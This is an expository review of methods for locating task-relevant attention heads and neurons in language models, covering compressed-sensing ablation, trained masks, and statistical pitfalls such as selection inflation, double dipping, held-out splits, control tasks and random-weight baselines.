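Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, wanted to find the five heads whose removal most damages a model's performance on a given task. In each evaluation, they set the outputs of a random set of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy. With M evaluations and N heads, the results form the system

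y = Φx + ε

In the equation y = Φx + ε, y lists the change in accuracy in each evaluation. Φ is a table with one row per evaluation and one column per head, with a 1 where the head was off and a 0 where it was on. The unknown x lists the change in accuracy from turning off each head, and ε is everything that adding up these separate changes leaves out, including interactions between heads.

With 100 evaluations and 1,024 heads, infinitely many choices of x fit the results. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) had already used ordinary linear regression to estimate each component's contribution from ablations, but without further assumptions this takes at least as many evaluations as there are components. Bair and colleagues add the same L1 penalty that sparse probes use, and minimise

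(1/2M) ‖y − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The penalty favours explanations that involve few heads. The intact model's accuracy is fitted as a constant, and then the five heads with the most negative coefficients are kept.

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a signal with few non-zero entries from few measurements. If only k of the N entries are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as k log(N/k). For five heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27, though the actual number also depends on a constant multiplier.

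The random sets should cover the heads evenly. If each head has an independent 2% chance of being switched off in each evaluation, about 13% of the heads will never be off in 100 evaluations, so the regression will have no information about them. Bair and colleagues therefore preferred a balanced design in which every head is off about equally often. For maths on Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off about 20 heads at a time, so each head was off in only about two of the 100 evaluations.

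### An example with six heads

Suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and solves 80% of problems with all of them on. Only head B matters, and switching it off lowers accuracy by 30 points. Four evaluations are enough to find B if each head is switched off in a different pair of evaluations, because accuracy falls to 50% only in the two where B is off.

| Evaluation | Heads off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
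| 1 | A, B, C | 50% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

Accuracy falls in evaluations 1 and 3, and B is the only head that was off in both. The results would also fit exactly if switching off either A or F lowered accuracy by 30 points and switching off E raised it by 30. The L1 penalty rules out this second explanation because the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 90, compared with 30 for B alone.

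If two heads matter, four evaluations may be too few. Suppose B contributes 30 points and E contributes 20, so the accuracies are 50%, 60%, 50% and 60%. The accuracies would be the same if A contributed 20, B contributed 10 and F contributed 20. The coefficients add up to 50 in both cases, so the penalty can't be used to choose between them. The method therefore has to assume sparsity, meaning that the number of heads that matter is small compared with the number of evaluations.

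It also needs the effects to be additive, meaning that removing several heads has roughly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose instead that B and C can replace each other, so accuracy falls by 30 points only when both are off, which happens only in evaluation 1. One of the explanations with the lowest penalty then assigns a 10-point loss to each of A, B and C and a 5-point gain to each of the other heads, even though A does nothing.

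### Five heads for school maths

On Llama 3.1 8B, 100 evaluations were enough to find five heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing them lowered accuracy from 78.5% by an average of 40.6 points over three random seeds, while accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. The five heads found by the search are not sufficient for the task, because the model did badly when Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others.

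The method was compared with two greedy searches. The full greedy search ablates each attention head in turn, selects the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats the process with that head still ablated. The one-shot version tests each head once and selects the top five.

| Method | Evaluations | Drop on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| One-shot greedy | 1,024 | 47.9 |
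| Independent random sets | 200 | 39.5 |
| Balanced random sets | 100 | 48.4 |

The last row shows a better result than the balanced method usually gets, since its average drop with 100 evaluations was 40.6 points. With 300 evaluations the average drop was 52.4 points, close to that of the full greedy search.

The count of 100 evaluations also excludes those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 random sets, each with three different proportions of heads switched off, and keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage. Running this grid from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing each head once would take. The method therefore saves compute mainly for researchers who can reuse settings that already work.

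Bair and colleagues conclude that capabilities are more localized in larger models, but the results for the Llama models don't support this after adjusting for their different starting accuracies. Removing five heads reduced GSM8K accuracy by 69% of its starting value in the 1B model, 62% in the 3B model and 52% in the 8B model.

### Large effects with low recall

With 100 evaluations, the method found 33% of the top five heads from the one-shot greedy search, and with 300 it found 53%. A random list would find about 0.5%. Still, most of the heads on a 100-evaluation list differ from those that direct testing would select.

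Removing the heads on such a list can still greatly reduce accuracy because two of them account for most of the drop. Removing only L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13 lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, so the choice of the other three heads matters little. Bair and colleagues also cite independent evidence that these two heads do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second.

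The method doesn't reliably find both heads. A recall of 33% over three runs means five matches out of a possible 15. Finding both heads in every run would have given at least six matches, so at least one run missed at least one of them. That run could still have produced a large drop, because removing a single head can be enough. In one published example, removing only the top-ranked head caused a drop of 28.1 points. A researcher who wants to identify the heads, and not just produce a large drop, should repeat the search with new random sets and keep the heads that recur.

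### How well do the assumptions hold?

The effect of that top-ranked head supports the sparsity assumption for maths. Bair and colleagues also report diminishing returns from removing more heads, but their figures for the first five don't show this clearly. The four heads after the first added 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the effects were additive and the ranking were accurate, each step would be smaller than the last. The ranking may be part of the problem, since L16H21 is only fourth on the list from what appears to be the same run.

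Sparsity also depends on the task. For questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, none of the methods found heads whose removal caused a large drop in accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads seemed to matter for all three subjects. Removing one of them reduced accuracy to about chance, but it did the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format. These heads probably help the model answer in that format rather than provide hazardous knowledge.

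The effects of removing individual components clearly don't add up in some cases. When Bair and colleagues removed the top head for swearing from Llama 3.1 8B, the number of swear words fell by 81.8%. When they removed the top two, it fell by only 75.0%, though with 12 prompts, some of the difference could be noise. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so if removing either of two heads eliminates nearly all the model's accuracy, removing both can't double the loss.

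Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested whether the effects of attention heads add up in GPT-2 small. They patched pairs of heads drawn from 36 heads in three layers, measured the change in gender bias, and subtracted the changes caused by patching each head alone. The difference was large for some pairs, so additivity doesn't hold in general.

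Bair and colleagues claim only that additivity is a reasonable approximation for the few heads that matter most. Their design helps because each evaluation switches off only 20 heads, which form 190 pairs. 100 evaluations therefore cover at most 19,000 of the roughly 524,000 pairs in the model, or less than 4%, so most interactions can't distort the estimates. But the method will almost certainly miss two heads that can replace each other, because it is unlikely to switch both off in the same evaluation. The large drops show that the method finds some important heads, but not how many it misses.

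### Universal heads

Some heads affect many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and exclude them from the search results. They found universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. The table shows how many points the model's scores changed when they removed one such head.

| Model and head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
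|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Removing a universal head often makes the model produce nonsense. Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. A search for maths heads would rank L1H29 first even though it has no special connection to maths, so it is sensible to filter it out.

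However, the filter makes it harder to interpret the claim that the selected heads are task-specific. Bair and colleagues point out that their method finds heads that affect only one task without searching for them, but they have already removed the heads that most obviously affect several tasks. They also give no numerical threshold for calling a head universal, and the boundary isn't obvious. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the universal head L0H27 lowers scores on the general benchmarks by 1.9 points, while removing the five heads they classify as specific to code lowers them by 2.2.

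### Do the selection examples count twice?

Bair and colleagues used the same 100 GSM8K problems to select the heads and choose the settings. They report accuracy on the full dataset and don't mention excluding those problems, so the final evaluation appears to include them.

Reusing selection problems in the evaluation can't matter much for GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 problems. Even if removing the heads had reduced accuracy on the 100 selection problems to zero, accuracy on the others must have fallen by at least 37 points to produce the reported average. MBPP's test set has only 500 problems, so the same worst case could account for Llama 3.1 8B's entire 11.7-point drop. For swearing and rhyming, about half of the evaluation prompts had already been used for selection.

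Results on other datasets are better evidence. Disabling the heads selected with GSM8K lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a separate set of sums by 60.2 points, and disabling those selected with MBPP lowered its accuracy on another coding test, HumanEval, by 15.9 points. The GSM8K heads also affected accuracy on sums in the 3B model, but had little effect in the 1B model, where disabling them reduced GSM8K accuracy from 32.9% to 10.1% but accuracy on sums only from 51.7% to 49.7%. In the 1B model, the search may have found heads that matter for reading or answering word problems and have little to do with arithmetic.

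### Adding interactions to the model

A regression can include interactions if it has a term for each combination of heads. If S is the set of heads that are off, the predicted score becomes

f(S) = β₀ + Σ xⱼ + Σ xⱼₖ + …

where the first sum covers the heads in S, the second covers the pairs in S, and further sums can cover larger groups. The number of terms grows quickly. With 96 heads there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three.

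In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues (2025) make this manageable by using a pattern they observed in language models: when several inputs interact, smaller subsets of them usually have effects too. Their algorithm records a model's outputs under many random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to them, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that checks whether head A is off and then whether head B is off can assign the pair a different value from the sum of their separate effects. The algorithm then extracts the most important interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues used it to find interactions between heads, within and across layers. Using these interactions, they could remove more heads from a model than they could with methods that score each head separately.

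Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX on GSM8K, using Llama 3.1 8B. Removing five heads that ProxySPEX selected with 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, while removing those their method selected with 300 lowered it by 41.1. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose.

The comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain 96 heads, while the other method searched all 1,024. This helped ProxySPEX, because both of the important maths heads are in those layers. But it had only a tenth of the budget that Butler and colleagues used for three layers in similar experiments. Testing the 96 heads one at a time would have taken 96 evaluations and should have found both important heads. Because two heads with strong individual effects dominate the task, it is a poor test of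 whether interactions are worth modelling.

### Training a mask for every component

Yan and colleagues search for the best set of components without first estimating each component's effect separately. They give each component i a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if they patch the component and 0 if they leave it alone. They aim to choose at most S components that have the largest possible effect ℓ(m) when patched together.

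Gradient descent can't search over zeros and ones directly, so they allow any value in between. A partly masked component outputs a mixture of its normal activation h and its activation h′ from an altered prompt:

(1 − mᵢ)h + mᵢh′

They then minimise

1/(1 + ℓ(m)) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term falls as the effect grows. The second term penalises every component in use, which keeps the set small. The third term is zero when a mask is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5, so it pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. All masks start at 0.5, and both penalties increase gradually during training. The search ends when no more than S masks are above 0.5.

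One experiment used prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she", and altered prompts with "he" in place of "she". The effect ℓ is the relative change in the model's preference for an anti-stereotypical continuation over a stereotypical one, so 0.2 means a 20% rise. The table shows the results for the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium.

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
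|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Trained masks | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Training the masks gave results close to those of the greedy search in much less time, because each training step updates every mask at once. But the best single head has an effect of 0.189 on its own, so the other 37 or so heads in the 10% set add very little. For a shortlist, testing each head separately and ranking them would have been nearly as useful. The trained masks also weren't always better than this ranking. With 10% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B, the ranking reached 0.450 and the masks 0.366.

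The differences are much larger for neurons. The 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons with the largest separate effects raised a similar bias ratio about 100-fold, while the 5% selected by the trained masks raised it about 68 million-fold. This gap is evidence that neurons interact, because if their effects simply multiplied, no set of the same size could raise the ratio more than the individually strongest neurons. The size of an increase doesn't show interaction by itself, because even independent effects on a ratio multiply. A thousand neurons that each raise the ratio by 1% would together raise it about 21,000-fold.

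It is less clear that the selected neurons are responsible for the bias in normal use. Yan and colleagues found that about half of the components push the measure up and the rest push it down. A search for the largest effect can select only those that push it up, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Yan and colleagues also do not describe separate test examples for these experiments, and one of their datasets has only 44 prompts.

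When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons into the same search, it selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 64 times as many neurons as heads by their count, and the neurons' combined effect was much stronger. They solved this by treating each layer's neurons as a single component, or block. In LLaMA-13B, the search then selected eight heads and two of these blocks, but it could no longer show which neurons inside the blocks mattered.

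### Blocks, heads and neurons in one search

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train masks for whole blocks and for their contents at the same time. Each neuron in the feedforward part of a layer has its own mask, and so does the block that contains it. They also scale the penalties so that the tens of thousands of neuron masks don't outweigh the few block masks.

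Here a mask of 1 keeps a component's normal activation and a mask of 0 replaces it with the activation from an altered prompt. The search therefore looks for a small set of components that can do the task while the rest of the model carries misleading information. The objective is to minimise

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ P(mᵢ ≠ 0)

L_faith measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the full model's. L_task penalises the pruned model if it doesn't score the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. The last sum is the expected number of components still in use. During training, each mask takes a random value that can be exactly 0 or 1, and the method learns how likely each mask is to be open.

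If a block's mask is off at the end of training, the method also switches off everything inside the block. A layer-first search can also exclude a whole block, but it does so before testing the contents. With the mask method, a block that seems unimportant early in training can become important again as the other masks change.

Haider and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, 12 feedforward blocks and 36,864 neurons. The model has to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names, choose a pronoun that fits a name, and complete a year so that a war ends after it began. They compared the results with Edge Pruning, a method that removes connections between heads and feedforward blocks. KL divergence is 0 if the pruned model's predictions match the full model's exactly.

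| Task | Heads left | Blocks left | Neurons left | Accuracy | KL divergence | KL divergence with Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 95.8% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Pronoun | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 98.4% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Year | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 99.2% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

These accuracies come from test prompts separate from the 150 to 200 training prompts. Edge Pruning kept every feedforward block and neuron, though it isn't designed to remove individual neurons. The smaller sets preserve the right answer, but on the first two tasks they reproduce the full model's predictions much less closely. Training took about six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning.

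The method is also practical for larger models, although the sets it finds there are too big to serve as shortlists. On the pronoun task, it removed about 95% of the heads and 81% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, leaving roughly 50 heads and 88,000 neurons for choosing between "he" and "she". Raising λ removes more components, but Haider and colleagues found that performance in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B dropped sharply beyond a certain value, so a researcher would need another way to rank the components that remain. The masks also don't show which of those components exchange information.

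## How selection makes chance look like structure

Every search described so far ends by keeping the components with the highest scores, whether the scores come from probes, ablations or trained masks. The scores on this list are too high on average, even if the researcher measured each component correctly. The search also returns a list when no component is related to the behaviour, and that list can look convincing.

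The argument has four steps:

1. A measured score is a true score plus noise, because it comes from a limited set of prompts. For component j, sⱼ = tⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ would average zero over many sets of prompts.
2. A search keeps the components with the largest sⱼ. A component can get there through a large tⱼ, a large eⱼ or some of both.
3. Components with lucky noise are therefore overrepresented on the list, and their measured scores exceed their true scores on average. This excess is selection inflation.
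4. If the researcher checks the list on the same prompts, each component still has the same eⱼ, so the check confirms the error.

Economists call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on language model rankings, traces it to 1971 work on oil lease auctions, where the winner is often the company that most overestimated the oil.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the excess. If true scores and noise both follow bell curves, and one leaves out errors that all candidates share, the winner's score is too high on average by

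(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are candidates. It grows slowly, from about 3.2 for 1,024 candidates to 4.6 for 348,160. If there are no true differences, h² is zero and the winner's whole lead is noise.

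### The best of 348,160 useless neurons

Suppose a researcher runs Gemma 3 4B on 200 prompts, 100 that it refuses and 100 that it answers, and records all 348,160 neurons. Suppose also that no neuron has anything to do with refusal. (This example and the next are calculations, not experiments, and they assume that the components vary independently.)

The correlation between one such neuron and the label is pure noise, with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. The chance that the largest of L independent standard normal draws stays below x is Φ(x)^L, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single draw. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) uses this formula to study such searches. A strong negative correlation is as useful to a probe as a positive one, so L is twice the number of neurons. The largest correlation is then typically about 4.75 standard deviations from zero, or 0.34. Correlation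 coefficients have slightly thinner tails than the normal distribution, which lowers this to 0.33.

A neuron with a correlation of 0.33 has an AUROC of about 0.69. The spread of AUROC scores expected by chance can be used to check this. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a useless classifier's AUROC on n test examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 200 examples the standard deviation is 0.041, so a score 4.75 standard deviations above 0.5 is also about 0.69.

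The ten best neurons have correlations between 0.29 and 0.33. Each separates the two class averages by about 0.64 standard deviations, and because their errors are independent, all ten together separate them by 0.64 × √10, or about 2. A probe on these neurons has an AUROC of about 0.92 and classifies about 85% of the 200 prompts correctly, but on new prompts its AUROC is 0.5. The real nine-neuron probe for hallucination in the same model reached only 0.811, so a high score means little unless we know which prompts it was measured on.

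Splitting the data after choosing the neurons doesn't help much. If the researcher picks the ten neurons using all 200 prompts, then fits the probe on 100 of the prompts and tests it on the other 100, the probe still scores about 80%, because the researcher chose neurons that happen to match the test prompts' labels too. Using 2,000 prompts would help a lot, lowering the best neuron's correlation to about 0.11 and the ten-neuron probe's AUROC on the selection data to about 0.67.

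### The most harmful of 1,024 harmless heads

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measures accuracy on 100 questions. Suppose also that no head matters for the task, but ablating one disturbs the model enough to turn four right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, on average. The measured drop is the difference between these two counts. Its variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so its standard deviation is about 2.8 points.

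The expected maximum of 1,024 such drops is about 3.2 × 2.8, or 9 points. If the two counts are treated as independent Poisson variables, which suit small counts better than a bell curve, the most likely maximum is 9 points and the average is 9.5. Removing any one of four or five heads would seem to lower the score by at least 8 points, which is enough for a respectable shortlist. With 1,000 questions, the largest drop would be only about 3 points. Some published effects are far too big to explain this way, such as the 28-point drop in maths accuracy from removing one head in the random-set experiments on this model.

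Real heads differ, so suppose their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured drops then have a variance of 4 + 8 = 12, a third of which reflects true differences. The top head's measured drop is about 11 points above the average, and by the formula about 7.5 of those points are noise. Measured effects in real models probably don't follow a bell curve, because a few heads can matter much more than the rest. That makes the strongest heads easier to identify, but the weaker ones remain doubtful.

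Keeping every component that scores above a threshold inflates scores, as choosing a single winner does, because both favour lucky noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of one candidate change that makes things worse by an amount e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. If the researcher accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements overstate the true effect by about 1.53e on average. Biau shows that stopping at the first candidate above a threshold has a similar result. If the threshold is higher than the true value and there are enough candidates, the reported score ends up close to the threshold.

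### What correlation between components changes

Components in a real model are not independent, which reduces the inflation. Biau considers the case where the errors of every pair of candidates have the same correlation ρ. The inflation is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because noise that moves all candidates together gives none of them an advantage. With ρ = 0.5, the largest apparent drop among the harmless heads would be about 6.5 points instead of 9.

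Only extreme correlation between neurons would eliminate the problem. If Gemma's neurons came in groups of 100 exact copies, there would be only about 3,500 distinct neurons, but the best correlation would fall only from 0.33 to about 0.26. The ten-neuron probe's AUROC would fall more, from 0.92 to about 0.65, because its ten neurons would all be copies of one neuron. But a researcher might take 100 neurons with the same chance pattern as corroborating each other.

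Correlation among candidates doesn't make the choice of winner more reliable. In Biau's examples with L independent or equally correlated candidates, repeating the whole search on new data selects the same candidate with probability 1/L, although the winning scores are very similar. In one example with 2,981 independent candidates and a true value of zero, the selected estimate averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033. This biased estimate varies about a third as much as the unbiased estimate for a candidate fixed in advance, which has a standard deviation of 0.100.

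If a second team repeated the search for refusal neurons on 200 new prompts, it would again find ten neurons with an AUROC of about 0.92, but almost certainly ten different ones. The two teams' scores can agree even if neither team's neurons track refusal, so a useful replication has to test the first team's neurons on the new prompts.

### Double dipping

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review the statistics of this problem in *Inference conditional on selection*. They define double dipping as naively using the same data both to choose a statistical question and to answer it. For example, a researcher who planned in advance to test whether neuron 4,071 is related to refusal can use the usual methods. If the researcher instead picked that neuron because it had the highest score, those methods can no longer give an unbiased answer from the same data.

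In one simulation, researchers picked the candidate with the highest measurement and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, but it did so in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets when the candidates didn't truly differ, 78% when the differences were medium, and 89% when they were strong. Double dipping, or using the same data to pick a candidate and to estimate its value, therefore does little harm when one component is far ahead of the rest but a lot of harm when all the effects are weak.

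The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for testing many candidates, widens each confidence interval according to their number. Neufeld and colleagues tested it with one candidate whose true value was four standard errors above zero and others at exactly zero. The wider intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. In those cases, the ordinary interval never contained it. The correction is therefore least reliable when the search has picked the wrong component.

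Fixing the selection rule before anyone sees the data prevents deliberate cherry-picking, but noise in the data still affects which ten neurons a script selects. The rule in the refusal example, "keep the ten largest correlations", was also fixed in advance, and it produced an AUROC of 0.92 although there was no real signal. As Biau points out, the same fluctuations enter both the choice and the reported score. The score would be unbiased if the researcher had chosen the neurons before seeing the data, but that would defeat the purpose of a search.

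A fixed rule prevents a researcher from trying several rules and reporting the most flattering one, provided that the stated rule is the one that actually ran. Seemingly minor differences in settings can change most of a shortlist. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports that its stored set of ten heads for one model came from an earlier labelling method and a different reference for the scores than the ones in the main text. Rerunning the procedure as described recovered three of the ten heads, and restoring only the original reference recovered seven.

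### Causal screens have the same problem

Ablation and patching measure effects rather than correlations, but picking the largest of many measured effects still inflates the estimate, as with the harmless heads. Ranking heads with a probe and then ablating the best ones on the same prompts may be safer. In Biau's model, if the errors in the selection score and the reported score have correlation ρ, the inflation is ρ times what it would be if the two scores were the same, so it disappears only when the errors are uncorrelated.

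Selection can also bias comparisons with a control. To show that an effect is specific, researchers often compare an intervention with a control at the same site, such as a shift along a random direction in the same layer. Suppose the intervention and the control have the same true effect in each of 32 layers, and the researcher chooses the layer where the intervention has the largest measured effect. If errors are independent, the intervention's noise in that layer averages about two standard errors above zero. The control's noise averages zero because it didn't influence the choice. The intervention therefore appears to have a larger effect than the control, even though their true effects are equal.

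Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, avoids this by never using the outcome of an intervention to choose a site. The study used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether models also draw on the sentence when they later explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where a decoder could best recover which option the expert had named, and divided the questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for a final test to be run only once.

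In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the direction that represents the recommended option moved the model's output on the selection questions by 0.18% of the shift caused by changing the recommendation, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero. A researcher who used only the selection questions could have reported a small but statistically significant effect.

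Choosing the site by decoding also has a drawback, because the model may not use information at the layer where it is easiest to decode. The best layers for decoding were the second and third in the Llama and smaller Qwen models, probably because the recommendation's own words are easiest to read near the input. A researcher could instead choose the layer by its causal effect on one set of questions and test it on another. This would remove the bias from noise, but Eftekharizadeh's stricter rule also avoids searching for whichever site happens to support the claim.

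In some causal searches, the top-ranked component has little more effect than a random one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how models follow misleading cues, such as a wrong answer that the user suggests. In four of five models, ablating the best of 40 to 50 heads reduced how often the model followed the cue by at most 0.01 more than ablating a random head did. A researcher who looked only at the top of the ranking might have named that head as the cause.

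### Does held-out data solve this?

Selecting components on one set of prompts and testing them on another removes the selection bias caused by sampling noise. The noise in the new prompts had no influence on the selection, so it doesn't favour the selected components. Neufeld and colleagues show that ordinary confidence intervals are valid again on the second set, even if the researcher explored the first set with no fixed plan. In the two calculations above, the ten-neuron probe's score would fall to 0.5 and the apparent 9-point drop would shrink to about zero.

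Splitting the prompts leaves less data for the search. Suppose that one of Gemma's 348,160 neurons truly has a correlation of 0.3 with refusal and the others are noise. If its measured correlation is also 0.3, about six noise neurons will score higher with 200 prompts, but about 850 will with 100. A researcher who splits 200 prompts in half would get an unbiased test of a shortlist that probably leaves out the one real neuron. Collecting more prompts is usually better than dividing a small set.

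The second set must also be independent of the first. Many datasets fill a few templates with different names, so a random split can put nearly identical prompts on both sides. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* compared random splits with splits that kept each context on one side. Random splits raised the AUROC by at most 0.011, so the leak was small, but in that dataset the prompts with and without the feature shared the same contexts by design. The second set also loses its independence if a researcher tests a shortlist on it, revises the shortlist after seeing the result and tests again on the same prompts, because those prompts are then part of the selection.

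Splitting the data works only for things that vary between the two sets. Neufeld and colleagues note that if each candidate has only one measurement, the second set contains no information about the selected candidate. Similarly, when researchers study a single trained model, no division of the prompts can show that another training run would have put the same feature in the same neurons.

More importantly, held-out prompts do not reveal errors shared by every prompt in the dataset. If the refused prompts are all longer than the others, a length detector will pass as a refusal detector on any number of held-out tests from that dataset. The flaw is in the labels rather than the sampling, and the remedy is better negative examples. A good held-out score also does not mean that only the chosen neurons could have achieved it, since many correlated neurons might do as well. *SOTA or Luck?* similarly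 argues that correcting a leaderboard score for selection does not establish that it measures the right thing.

Eftekharizadeh's result for Llama 3.2 3B shows that an effect can hold up on new data without being specific to the recommendation. A direction for the recommended option had the largest effect in the study on the test questions, although it was only 0.28% of the shift from changing the recommendation itself. Its effect was larger than those of random directions with a similar geometry in all three runs. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and fitted a direction with the same procedure, the new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were similar in size, so bigger edits can't explain this. The control isn't perfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, but it shows that most of the effect may have little to do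 with the recommendation.

Holding out a whole category can be more informative than holding out random prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* selected heads using all but one kind of misleading cue, then patched them on the remaining kind. In Llama, the selected heads restored the original behaviour in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the cue, while random heads averaged 1% to 6%. The top two heads were also the same whichever cue was left out. Neither sampling noise nor a quirk of one prompt type plausibly explains these results.

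### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on held-out sentences by memorising words, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks and the selectivity score, which were later used to show that the Gaussian classifier memorised words. The control task for parts of speech gives every word a random tag from the same 45 tags as the real task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early model that represents each word according to its context, and the percentages below are for ELMo's first layer.

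| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network memorises so well that its extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a neural network did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

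Control tasks can change which layer a researcher would shortlist. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

The search for neurons has a large capacity to fit noise, even though sparse probes look safe by this standard because they have so few parameters. Picking one of the 9 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five neurons in a Gemma layer is equivalent to making about 60 yes-or-no decisions. A fair control must therefore repeat the selection with the random labels, not just refit the probe on neurons selected using the real labels.

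Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that predicting random tags is an unnatural and rather trivial task, which a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. In its experiments, accuracy on the random tags fell substantially for all three probing methods when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore partly reflects how clearly the model represents word identity, so comparing selectivity between models is risky. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and it can detect memorisation with little compute.

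### Models that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with a network that has random weights. If a method finds the same structure there, training can't have produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

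The paper reproduces this with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Many combinations of layer and direction correlated significantly with the reviews' sentiment before any correction, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the spurious correlations but not the probe's success, which persists on held-out reviews because a random network still passes on information about its input. A review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

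The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained model with many random ones. For B random models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random models, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random models, although the later layers moved further ahead of them.
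- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random models.
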